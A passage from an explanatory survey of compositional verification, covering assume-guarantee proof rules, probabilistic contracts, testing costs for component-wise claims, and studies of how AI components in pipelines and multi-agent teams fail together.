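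This dependence on narrow interfaces is a problem for components that exchange free text. If each distinct message counted as an action, messages of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would give k = 10⁴⁰⁰. Engineers would first have to sort the messages into a few kinds, such as "approves the payment" and "refuses it". If a language model did the sorting, the proof would depend on a step that would sometimes be wrong. The interface between an agent and a payment system is much easier to define if the system accepts only an account number and an amount, because ordinary code can check both.

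### When dividing the system pays

Păsăreanu and colleagues compared learning with monolithic verification, which checks the whole system at once. Besides the Mars rover software, they modelled a self-service petrol station and Chiron, a system for building user interfaces. These are some of their times, in seconds, for the version of learning that used the basic rule and reduced interfaces:

| Model | Size | Learning | Monolithic |
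|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 4 users | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Mars rover | 5 users | 35.2 | 27.7 |
| Mars rover | 6 users | 91.8 | out of memory |
| Petrol station | 4 customers | 22.5 | 0.13 |
| Petrol station | 5 customers | 46.9 | 0.78 |
| Chiron, one property | 5 artists | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Chiron, another property | 5 artists | over 30 minutes | 1.5 |

The rover property required that the vehicle never drive and communicate at the same time, since both use the same resources. With six users, learning finished in 92 seconds and used 47 megabytes, while monolithic verification exceeded the computer's one-gigabyte memory limit. Learning has a high fixed overhead because it repeats many small checks, but on this model, going from four users to five made it only 2.6 times slower, while the monolithic check became 19 times slower.

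On the petrol station, learning was still 60 times slower with five customers. A rough projection from two points, assuming both times keep growing at their last rate, has learning overtaking the other method at nine customers, when each would take about a quarter of an hour. But learning can do much worse, as the Chiron results show. The researchers chose the petrol station and Chiron properties because learning had performed poorly on them in an earlier study, so these cases are harder than typical ones.

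*Breaking up is hard to do* (Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008) examined the question more systematically. When a system has more than two modules, an engineer has to decide which ones to group together, and a poor choice could make assume-guarantee reasoning look worse than it is. The researchers therefore tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, using two verification tools, and then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks. They called the results "discouraging". Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle a larger system than monolithic verification in only a few cases, and in those cases the system was only a few sizes larger.

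The rover and petrol station figures are compatible with this finding. The gain was small, from five users to six, and it depended on dividing the system well and finding a small interface. An engineer who has to try every division will do much more work than the table shows, because ten modules can be split into two groups in 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways. However, these comparisons measure only the work needed for a single proof and don't count the work saved when a team replaces one component and keeps the proof about the others.

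A common way to prove that a system has a safety property is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step and implies the property. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, argue that these invariants become complicated mainly because they must stay true after every step of the entire system. They propose dividing the system into components and giving each a contract.

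### Contracts proposed by language models

All these methods start from a description of the components and a property to prove. Most software has neither, and programmers seldom write down what each function requires of its callers. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to fill this gap for ordinary code. In its system, BMC-Agent, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 propose a contract for each function, and a bounded model checker tests it. The checker examines all inputs but follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

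Their example is a function called read_u32, which reads four bytes from memory, starting at an address it receives, and combines them into a number. It doesn't check that four bytes are available. The system proceeds in five steps:

1. An agent proposes the assumption that the address isn't empty.
2. The checker finds a counterexample, an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it, so that the function reads past the end.
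3. The system examines the places in the program that call read_u32 and finds none that would supply such an address. The counterexample therefore reveals a gap in the contract, and no caller currently triggers a fault.
4. The agent strengthens the assumption to say that four bytes must be readable.
5. The checker proves the function safe under this assumption.

When the system later checks a function that calls read_u32, it uses the contract in place of the code. The caller has to establish that four bytes are readable, just as Output had to satisfy A.

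Strengthening a condition is dangerous because an agent can make any counterexample disappear by assuming it away, including one that exposes a real bug. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check that the known callers already meet each new condition. In a run on 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI, it attempted 611 refinements and rejected 95 proposed changes. It reported 43 possible bugs, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them by reading the code. They estimated the cost at about 15 cents per function.

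BMC-Agent was tested on 29 Linux driver programs that each contained a known reachable error. It found the error in 18, while the same model checker without the agents found it in ten. With or without the agents, the checker found all seven bugs in a set of smaller programs from an Amazon library and proved 18 of 20 correct programs safe. The agents helped on code too large for the checker to handle in one piece, where assume-guarantee reasoning is supposed to help.

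BMC-Agent also found faults in widely used software. The researchers proposed 42 fixes to Linux, and its maintainers had accepted 14 of them by 23 November 2026. The researchers also confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects, including 32 in U-Boot, a program that starts computers.

A clean result from BMC-Agent is weaker than the proof about the channel. It covers loops only up to the chosen limit, and it depends on a contract that an agent inferred from the code and its callers. Programs outside the project can also call read_u32. BMC-Agent can't examine those callers, so if one passes an address with only three readable bytes, the function will still read past the end.

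## Composing guarantees that hold with a probability

The proof rules described so far need an assumption that holds in every run. A radio link that loses one message in a hundred doesn't satisfy "every message arrives", so an engineer can't use that assumption to prove anything about the receiving program. An AI model that is right 95% of the time causes the same problem. Computer scientists have responded by attaching a probability to each assumption and guarantee.

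### The rule and its check

*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates its rule with a controller that switches off a device. When the controller detects a fault, it should send a warning and then a shutdown command, but with probability 0.2 it omits the warning. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, but fails 10% of the time without one. The property P is "the device never fails", and the assumption A is "the warning comes before the shutdown".

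Let ⟨A⟩≥a mean that A holds with probability at least a. If M1 is the device and M2 the controller, then from

⟨A⟩≥a M1 ⟨P⟩≥p and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩≥a

an engineer may conclude

⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩≥p.

This is the basic assume-guarantee rule with a minimum probability on each side.

The engineer has to describe each component as a probabilistic automaton, which lists the component's states, the actions possible in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. Where several actions are possible, the model doesn't have to give their probabilities, because the choice may depend on the component's surroundings. A complete set of such choices is called an adversary, and a guarantee must hold under every adversary.

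For the controller and the device, with p = 0.98, the check has three steps:

1. The model checker examines the controller alone and finds that the warning comes first with probability 0.8, so a = 0.8.
2. It examines the device alone. The surroundings now decide whether to send a warning, so let y be the probability that they do. The device then works with probability y + 0.9(1 − y), which equals 0.9 + 0.1y.
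3. It looks for an adversary that satisfies the assumption and breaks the guarantee, which means a value of y with y ≥ 0.8 and 0.9 + 0.1y < 0.98. There is none, so the combined system works with probability at least 0.98.

Larger models have many unknowns like y. The search is then a linear program, a standard problem in which each constraint bounds a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers.

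The rule is valid because any adversary for the pair also determines how each component behaves. Step 1 covers this adversary when it is restricted to the controller, so A holds with probability at least 0.8. The adversary therefore satisfies the assumption in step 3 when it is restricted to the device, so P holds with probability at least 0.98.

The formula 0.9 + 0.1y also gives the trade-off between the two components. In a longer version of the work, *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2013), Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues calculate that a buyer who accepts 0.97 needs a warning only 70% of the time and could choose a cheaper controller. They also extend the rule to guarantees that something eventually happens and to averages of quantities such as time or energy use, provided every component keeps taking steps.

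An AI model's test score doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of test images and always gives the same answer to the same image. An adversary may choose only images that the classifier gets wrong, so the guaranteed probability of a correct answer is 0. An engineer can raise it to 0.95 by adding a component that draws images from the test distribution, but the proof then covers only systems whose images come from that distribution.

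### What the rule achieved on large models

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on two protocols. In the first, several networked processes must agree on a value, and each round uses a shared random coin. The coins of different rounds don't interact, so the researchers analysed them separately, combined the results and used them as an assumption about the processes. The second protocol, Zeroconf, lets a new computer choose an address on a local network. The computer sends several probes to check whether another machine already has that address.

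These are some of the results. "Error" is the highest probability that the property fails, and K is a setting of the shared coin.

| Model | States in the whole system | Time, whole | Time, by parts | Error, whole | Error bound, by parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 2 processes, 3 rounds, K = 2 | 5,158 | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Agreement, 3 processes, 3 rounds, K = 2 | 1.4 million | 3,589 s | 23.5 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
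| Agreement, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 2 | 150 million | 20,372 s | 200 s | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| Agreement, 3 processes, 4 rounds, K = 20 | 2.0 billion | out of memory | 243 s | unknown | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, unused address, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 142 s | 32 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf, ready by a deadline, 2 probes | 1.1 million | 21 s | 32 s | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

On the agreement protocol, the method was up to 150 times faster, and its error bounds matched the exact values wherever the researchers could compare them. Most speedups reported for the non-probabilistic rule are much smaller, but this protocol is unusually easy to divide into components. The method was less accurate for the maximum expected number of steps. For three processes, four rounds and K = 2, it gave an upper bound of 260 steps, while the exact value was 212.

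The Zeroconf bounds are correct but can be very loose. With eight probes, the bound is more than 9,000 times the true error. Going from four probes to six reduces the true error by a factor of 28, from 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, but the bound falls only from 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. A designer who relied on the bounds could therefore wrongly reject the extra probes as almost useless.

### Finding the assumption automatically

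The researchers wrote these assumptions by hand. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) adapted L*, the algorithm earlier researchers had used to learn ordinary assumptions. L* generates an assumption without a probability, and the model checker computes how often it would have to hold.

For the controller and the device, L* first generates the assumption "no shutdown ever occurs". The checker finds that this would be sufficient if it held with probability 0.8, but the controller always shuts the device down eventually. In the counterexample, the controller detects a fault, warns the device and shuts it down. This run does no harm, so the assumption must allow it. L* next generates "the warning comes before the shutdown", which completes the proof.

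If the requirement is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the checker finds a real violation. The controller omits the warning with probability 0.2 and the device then fails with probability 0.1, so 2% of runs fail, but the requirement allows only 1%. One bad run can't refute such a requirement, so the checker has to collect enough bad runs for their total probability to exceed the limit.

The learned assumptions were small. In a model of three processes reaching agreement, a component with 38,193 states needed an assumption with only 14. Learning and checking took 14 minutes, while a check of the whole system hadn't finished after 24 hours. But the rule is incomplete, so a property may be true of the system even though no assumption of the permitted kind can prove it. Feng and colleagues therefore made their program report a lower and an upper bound on the probability when it can't determine whether the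 property holds. In their tests, the lower bound matched the exact answer wherever one was available. The upper bound was sometimes exact too, but for the agreement protocol it was the trivial bound of 1.

### Contracts with probabilities

The rule applies to components that already have models. Engineers who divide work among suppliers need to write requirements for parts that don't exist yet and check that those requirements will be sufficient. Contract theories let them do this. One contract refines another if every component that meets the first also meets the second.

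*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) lets a contract state that some inputs are random and leave others open. *Probabilistic contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) developed this into a theory of contracts for reliability and availability. In engineering, reliability is usually the probability that a system works without interruption for a given period, and availability is the share of time it works. A server that is certain to go down for one hour in every thousand has 99.9% availability, but its reliability over a thousand hours is zero. Delahaye and colleagues showed how to reduce checking their contracts to standard verification problems. Kwiatkowska and colleagues noted that a conference version of the theory allowed fewer open choices than their own automata and didn't cover a practical implementation.

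Two theories followed in 2024. Hampus and Nyberg, in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, allow time and physical quantities such as speed to vary continuously, as they do in a car. They list machine learning as a source of uncertainty, along with hardware failures and sensors reporting objects that aren't there. The journal version uses an automatic emergency brake to illustrate their rules for dividing a contract. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues proposed the second theory, which Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, cite as a refinement that deals with conditional probabilities.

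Hampus and Nyberg give a typical requirement in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata*, which is that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be less than 0.05. If the system becomes unsafe only when a sensor or a controller fails, it is enough to keep the probability of failure in that time below 0.02 for the sensor and below 0.03 for the controller, because the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the two. Keeping each below 0.03 is not enough, even if the failures are independent, because the probability that at least one fails could approach 1 − 0.97² ≈ 0.059.

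The statement "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" can be true in 95% of runs even if the component often fails when the assumption holds. Suppose the assumption holds in 10% of runs, and the component breaks its guarantee in half of those. The statement is false in 5% of runs, since it counts as true whenever the assumption fails. But a customer who always meets the assumption will see the component fail half the time, so that customer needs the conditional probability of the guarantee given the assumption, which is 0.5.

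### When every part has to work

Without detailed models of the parts, an engineer may know only how often each one works in the combined system. Suppose a system needs three parts, and each works in 99% of runs. In 1,000 runs, each part fails ten times. If no two parts fail in the same run, 30 runs go wrong and 970 succeed. If they all fail in the same ten runs, 990 succeed. Other patterns give results in between. For parts with success probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

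1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ Pr(all work) ≤ the smallest pᵢ,

where a negative value on the left counts as 0. If the failures are independent, the probability is the product of the pᵢ.

| Parts | Success of each | At least | If independent | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.9703 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |

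Proving that failures are independent would gain very little when the parts are reliable. For all twenty parts of a system to succeed with probability 0.99, each part needs a success rate of about 0.9995 whether or not the engineer can assume independence. The larger gain comes from correlated failures, which tend to occur in the same runs and so leave more runs with no failure.

These limits are the best possible when only the success rates are known, but knowing how the parts work can give tighter ones. Adding up failure rates would guarantee only 0.8 for the controller and the device, because it counts every missing warning as a failed shutdown. The probabilistic rule gave 0.98 because the model of the device included its 90% chance of shutting down correctly without a warning.

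### When one part backs up another

Correlation has the opposite effect when a system fails only if several parts fail together. Suppose two checks screen for harmful outputs, and each misses 5% of them. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The pair misses none if the two checks never miss the same output, and still misses 5% if they always do.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues have a proof rule for such a pair. If one component meets its guarantee with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, then at least one guarantee holds with probability

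p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂,

which is 0.9975 for the two checks. But the rule requires that the components share no actions, so that they really are independent. Two language models that read the same text don't meet this condition, since both may find the same text confusing.

Wrongly assuming independence causes a far larger error for the two checks than for a system where every part has to work. If three parts each fail 1% of the time, assuming independence gives a system failure rate of 2.97%, and the true rate can't exceed 3%. For the two checks, the same assumption gives 0.25%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%, which is 20 times higher. Testers can measure the overlap by running the second check on outputs that the first one missed. If it misses 40% of those, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%.

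If all the parts of a system use the same language model, their shared weaknesses may help or hurt. A system that needs a planner, a translator and a summariser to succeed together does better if they fail on the same tasks, but a model that checks another is more useful if it fails on different tasks from the model it checks.

### Four formulas for three safety layers

Bensalem and colleagues apply this arithmetic to agents controlled by language models. They propose three safety layers, which check the agent's plan, its surroundings and its movements, and every layer has to work. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the layers meet their guarantees, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ the events in which they don't. The paper gives four formulas for the probability that the system is safe, and its appendix tries them on an invented example of a care robot:

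| Name used here | Formula | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sum bound | Pr(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 | 0.770 |
| Pairwise bound | Pr(safe) ≥ the sum bound + Pr(F₁ ∩ F₂) + Pr(F₁ ∩ F₃) + Pr(F₂ ∩ F₃) | 0.830 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | Pr(safe) = 1 − Pr(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃) | 0.826 |
| Chain rule | Pr(safe) = p₁ × Pr(layer 2 works, given 1) × Pr(layer 3 works, given 1 and 2) | 0.857 |

The example assumes that the three layers succeed in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs. Each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, and all three fail together in 0.4%.

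The sum bound is valid, and it is the lower limit from the previous arithmetic. The pairwise bound is wrong as printed in the May 2026 version, in both the main text and the appendix. It is presented as a lower bound on safety, but the formula gives an upper bound. Suppose the three layers always fail together, with probability 0.1. The system is then safe with probability 0.9. The sum bound gives 0.7, and adding three pair terms of 0.1 gives 1.0. The same error appears in the robot example, where the stated lower bound of 0.830 exceeds the exact value of 0.826.

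The error comes from runs in which all three layers fail. Adding the three failure rates counts such a run three times. The formula then removes it once for each of the three pairs, which leaves zero, as if the run had been safe. A valid lower bound adds back only two of the three pair terms, preferably the largest two:

Pr(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + (two of the pair terms).

A run with three failures now correctly counts once. A run with two failures counts once if its pair is among those added back and twice if not, and counting it twice only makes the bound more cautious. The corrected bound is exact for the layers that always fail together, where it gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. For the robot it gives 0.770 + 0.04 = 0.81, which is below 0.826 and better than the sum bound.

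More frequent joint failures raise the pairwise bound, but they do not necessarily increase the true risk, contrary to another warning in the appendix. If each pair of layers fails together in 3% of runs, and all three layers fail in those same runs, the robot is safe with probability 1 − (0.23 − 0.09 + 0.03) = 0.83, compared with 0.77 if there were no joint failures. The pairwise bound gives 0.86, which overstates safety by three percentage points. The warning would be correct for layers that back each other up.

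Inclusion–exclusion and the chain rule are both exact, so they should agree. They give 0.826 and 0.857 because the example's inputs contradict each other. The chain rule calculation assumes that the second layer works 94% of the time when the first one does. Given the other figures, that could only be true if the two layers failed together in 4.3% of runs instead of 2%. Consistent conditional probabilities would be about 0.916 and 0.949, which give a product of 0.826.

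Bensalem and colleagues recommend the chain rule as the target for certification because each factor corresponds to one layer. But a conditional probability describes a combination of layers, so a tester has to run the first two together to measure how often the second works when the first does. If a developer replaces the first layer, the second will receive different plans, and the tester has to measure its factor again. The factors show where failures occur, but unlike a contract for a single part, they can't be reused in another system without new tests.

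### What it costs to test the parts

Suppose a customer requires a failure rate below 0.3%. If the true rate were f, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs would be (1 − f)ⁿ. A tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below f once this probability is no more than 0.05. For f = 0.003, that takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 997.1,

or 998 runs without a failure. A test plan that allowed one failure would need 1,580.

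Bensalem and colleagues point out that standard formulas of this kind don't fit an agent's behaviour, because each step depends on the ones before it. A tester therefore can't treat steps as independent trials, but can treat complete runs that way if each starts afresh on a task drawn at random from the same distribution.

The alternative is to show that each of three parts fails less than 0.1% of the time, so that the whole fails less than 0.3% of the time. All three claims have to be right, so the tester divides the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Each part then needs

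n = ln(0.05/3) / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,092.3,

or 4,093 runs without a failure, which makes 12,279 in total. With twenty parts, each would have to stay below 0.015%, and the total would be about 800,000 runs. A test of the whole would still take 998.

Good parts may also fail the longer test. If each of three parts has a true failure rate of only 0.01%, there is a 29% chance that all three complete 4,093 runs each without a failure. A system made from them has a failure rate of at most 0.03%, so it has at least a 74% chance of completing 998 runs without a failure.

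Much of the extra testing comes from making a separate claim about each part. If the tester needs to know only that the three failure rates add up to no more than 0.3%, then 999 runs of each part without a failure are enough. These 2,997 short runs may take about as much effort as 998 runs of the whole system. But the result applies only to those three parts together. It doesn't show that any one of them has a rate below 0.1%, so the tester can't combine one part's result with another supplier's claim of 0.1%.

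Testing separate claims about each part saves effort when the same parts are used in many systems. If every run takes the same effort, testing three parts takes as much as testing 12.3 complete systems, so each part has to be used in at least 13. If one run of the complete system takes as much effort as one run of each of the three parts combined, five systems are enough.

Suppose a company offers several versions of each of the three parts, and customers may combine them freely:

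| Versions of each part | Parts | Possible systems | Runs to test the parts | Runs to test every system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 12,279 | 998 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 36,837 | 26,946 |
| 4 | 12 | 64 | 49,116 | 63,872 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 122,790 | 998,000 |

When a developer replaces a part in a single system, however, the new part needs 4,093 runs to support a claim of its own, while retesting the whole system takes 998. A developer with one product that changes every month will therefore usually do better to retest the whole system.

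Reuse also saves work only if each part receives the same kind of inputs in every system as it did in its tests. A test of the whole system doesn't rely on this, because each part receives its inputs from the actual parts around it.

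## Why AI components that pass their own tests fail together

An AI component's test result holds only for inputs like those in the test, and in a system other components supply the inputs.

### The assumption inside a success rate

An error rate of 2% can be written as a contract. Its assumption is that the inputs are drawn from Q, the distribution of the test inputs, and its guarantee is that at most 2% of the answers are wrong. The error rate alone leaves out the assumption. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model's inputs can change even if its test set stays fixed, because they also depend on the upstream models whose outputs it receives. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the upstream component, whose developers may never have seen Q.

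How much can the error rate rise? Let E be the set of inputs on which a component g makes an error, and let Q′ be the distribution of the inputs it receives in the system. Two upper bounds follow from the definitions:

Q′(E) ≤ Q(E) + TV(Q, Q′)

Q′(E) ≤ r × Q(E)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and Q′ give to any one set of inputs. E is such a set, so its probability can't rise by more than TV. The number r is the largest density ratio, Q′(x)/Q(x), over all inputs x. If no single input is more than r times as likely as it was in the test, no set of inputs is either.

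Suppose g sorts customers' letters. In the test, 10% of the letters were long, and g missorted 2% of all letters. In the system, another component handles most of the short letters, so half of the letters that reach g are long. If the letters haven't otherwise changed, r is 5 and g's error rate can't exceed 10%. It reaches 10% if g sorts every short letter correctly and missorts a fifth of the long ones. If g missorts 1% of short letters and 11% of long ones, its error rate rises from 2% to 6%.

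The total variation distance in this example is 0.4, so the other bound allows an error rate of up to 42% and is little help. That bound is more useful when the upstream component adds a few inputs of a new kind. If 1% of the letters are in a language that never appeared in the test, r is infinite, but the distance is only 0.01 and the error rate can't exceed 3%.

Neither bound is useful if everything the upstream component sends is new. Suppose g was tested on letters written by people and now receives summaries written by a language model. No summary appeared in the test, so the distance is 1, r is infinite, and g could be wrong every time. This is common with free text. Even where the two distributions overlap, a tester can hardly estimate r from samples, because almost every text occurs only once.

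Both bounds also assume that the right answer to an input stays the same. Suppose g reads summaries and decides whether a customer should get a payment reminder. If a new summariser leaves out that a customer has already paid, g may receive the same text as in its test, where a reminder was the right answer. Errors can then increase even though the distribution of texts hasn't changed.

### A caption with no single culprit

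Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined these problems in a system that wrote captions for photographs. It is now a historical example, but few studies since have taken a system apart so thoroughly. Three models worked in sequence:

1. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, each with a confidence score, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
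2. A language model turned the list into 500 likely sentences. It had no access to the picture.
3. A reranker compared the sentences with the picture and chose one.

People recruited online judged the captions of 1,000 photographs and found 57.8% satisfactory.

One of the bad captions described a blender sitting on top of a cake, but there was no blender in the image. The detector had listed one with a low score of 0.57. The language model had written an odd sentence using the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Unlike in the tax program, checking each part against its input doesn't identify one part as the cause. All three models did rather badly with what they received, and none broke a stated rule.

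In another photograph, a teddy bear was wearing glasses. The detector's list wrongly included a computer, and the caption placed the bear on top of one. When the researchers removed the computer from the list and gave the remaining words full confidence, the caption became less accurate. It described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, because the language model rated a bear with glasses as unlikely and added a person to wear them.

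To find out which model was most worth improving, Nushi and colleagues had people correct each model's output by hand and then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version:

| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
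| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities lowered the success rate slightly, partly because the language model could not always form sensible phrases from the new words and wrote, for example, of a woman "holding an office". The drop was seven photographs in 1,000, which could be chance, so the teddy bear example is better evidence that a correction can do harm.

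On average, the three models' repairs hardly interfered with one another. Separately they added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and together they added 29.1. But for some photographs a repair made the result worse, which the averages don't show.

### Improvements that defeat themselves

The language model in the captioning system had not been trained on corrected lists, so retraining it might have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues studied cases where retraining isn't enough. They call a change to a model a self-defeating improvement if the model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse, even after the downstream model is retrained.

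Researchers found that improving one model in a system could make other models perform worse, even after those models were retrained. They studied a system of the kind a self-driving car might use, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images and two others use its output to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with a version trained to minimise a different kind of error, then retrained the detectors. The new distance model's average test error was 1.21, down from 1.28. With one detector design, however, the score for cars fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and the score for pedestrians fell from 34.4 to 27.6. With a second design, the score for cars fell by about one point, and the score for pedestrians was unchanged on one measure and two points lower on another.

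The two detectors got worse for different reasons. The new distance model reduced the error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but increased it from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most cars are far away, so the car detector got worse even though the average error over all distances fell.

The pedestrian test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model's distance estimates were better. But the detector had also been trained on pedestrians farther away, and Wu and colleagues think the noisier data about them made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

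Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts:

avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error comes from information that the upstream model has lost or distorted and that even an ideal downstream model could not recover. Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple to use the information it receives. Estimation error arises when the downstream model has too few training examples to learn to use that information. A better upstream model can increase any of the three. The car detector suffered from upstream error, and the pedestrian detector probably from one of the other two.

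If two upstream models make opposite errors, a downstream model can learn to combine their outputs into a perfect answer. Correcting one of the upstream models then removes information the downstream model was using, and retraining can't recover it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example, but they expect such dependence in practice, for instance between a model that predicts ad clicks and one that predicts purchases.

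The two bounds on the error rate don't cover self-defeating improvements, because the bounds compare one fixed component on two sets of inputs, and here the detectors changed. Accurate distances can still help. The car detector's score rose from 39.9 to 68.1 when it was given the true distances.

Changes that are harmless individually can also cause harm when combined. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and improves its own instructions in rounds. In one run it accepted seven changes at once, each of which was safe individually. Afterwards it recognised 94% of the real images but only 72% of the fakes, whereas it had previously been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds didn't undo the damage.

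### An old problem with weaker specifications

Kästner and colleagues argue that these failures are feature interactions. Engineers divide large systems into components because nobody can keep a whole system in mind, and they know that the division relies on simplifications. It usually works anyway, and most browser or blog plugins are compatible with each other. When it fails, the cause is a specification that didn't account for another component. Machine-learned models have even weaker specifications, so Kästner and colleagues expect more of these failures, but not fundamentally new kinds.

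If they are right, engineers can reuse methods from telephones and cars, such as isolating components and preparing default resolutions. The captioning system gives some reason to doubt this. Once engineers had found the conflict between call waiting and call forwarding, they could state it in a sentence and write code for it. The conflict over the teddy bear is much harder to state because it depended on a particular list of words and scores, and a slightly different list might have given a good caption.

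Kästner and colleagues also object to their own comparison on the grounds that learned systems don't have to be divided. People divide systems because of the limits of the human mind, and a learning algorithm that adjusts millions of numbers at once doesn't share those limits. Some entrants in the captioning competition trained a single model for the whole task. In self-driving, Baidu's Apollo system combined 18 models, and Sens and colleagues mention perception systems with up to 28. Other researchers, however, have trained one network to turn camera images directly into steering angles. Developers of learned systems divide them by choice, to build in knowledge about the task or to reuse a model trained on other data.

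The objection has proved largely right for captions, since a current multimodal model can describe a photograph without a separate detector and reranker. When one model does the whole job, the developer tests it on the whole job, and there are no separate component tests to mislead anyone. But reuse has brought the problem back on a larger scale. The factory robot that sorts car parts uses one model for planning and another for movement. Developers of AI agents add tools, instruction files and further agents, often written by people who don't know of one another, and nobody trains the combination.

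### Failures in teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied teams of language-model agents built with seven popular frameworks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers collected 1,642 records of runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents (such as one ignoring what another had told it) for 32.3%, and poor checking of results for 23.5%. Reorganising a team without changing its model improved results by up to 15.6%, which suggests that the way the agents were combined caused some of the failures.

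The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates are out of date. The study also covered only teams of agents. A single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks, so the percentages don't measure how much harm came from combining agents.

Some failures are simple mismatches at the interface. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse framework, which had done unusually badly with one small model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures were outputs in the wrong format, and the rest were wrong answers. Developers can prevent most format errors by forcing the output into a fixed format.

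A fixed format doesn't help when a message is well formed but lacks substance. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating the probability of an event. The later agents produced a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Any number between 0 and 1 satisfies the interface, even if no evidence supports it.

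Finding which agent caused a multi-agent system to fail is still a research problem. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several recent methods, including some that replay a failed run with one step changed to see whether the outcome changes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because several causes can interact.

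Measuring an interaction requires tests of the same component alone and in company. Several studies from 2026 did this.

### Two skills for one job

Coding agents such as Claude Code can load "skills", folders of written instructions for a particular job. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) wrote 16 pairs of skills to test what happens when an agent has two for the same job. In one pair, both skills explain how to write the short note that accompanies a change to a program. One requires the note to start with a word such as "feat:" and the other with a ticket number, so no note can satisfy both. But most of their rules are compatible. For example, one requires a line about risk, and the other requires a line about how to undo the change.

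The tests covered seven language models and used ordinary code to check every rule. With one skill loaded, the models followed 93–99% of its rules. Adding a skill for a different job made no difference. With a second skill for the same job, the models followed 61–62% of each skill's rules on average.

The contradictory rule accounts for little of this drop. Each skill has six rules, and an ideal note would follow all six of one skill and five of the other, an average of 92%. A note that followed all of one skill's rules but only the one rule it shares with the other skill would average 58%. The measured average is close to 58% because in 45–78% of outputs, depending on the model, the models followed every rule unique to one skill and none unique to the other.

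The main cause was the worked example at the end of each skill, which the models treated as an instruction. When the researchers deleted one skill's example, 67–93% of the outputs that followed only one skill followed the other one, on all but one of the models they tried. When they ended both files with the same example, which followed both skills, only 1–15% of outputs followed just one skill.

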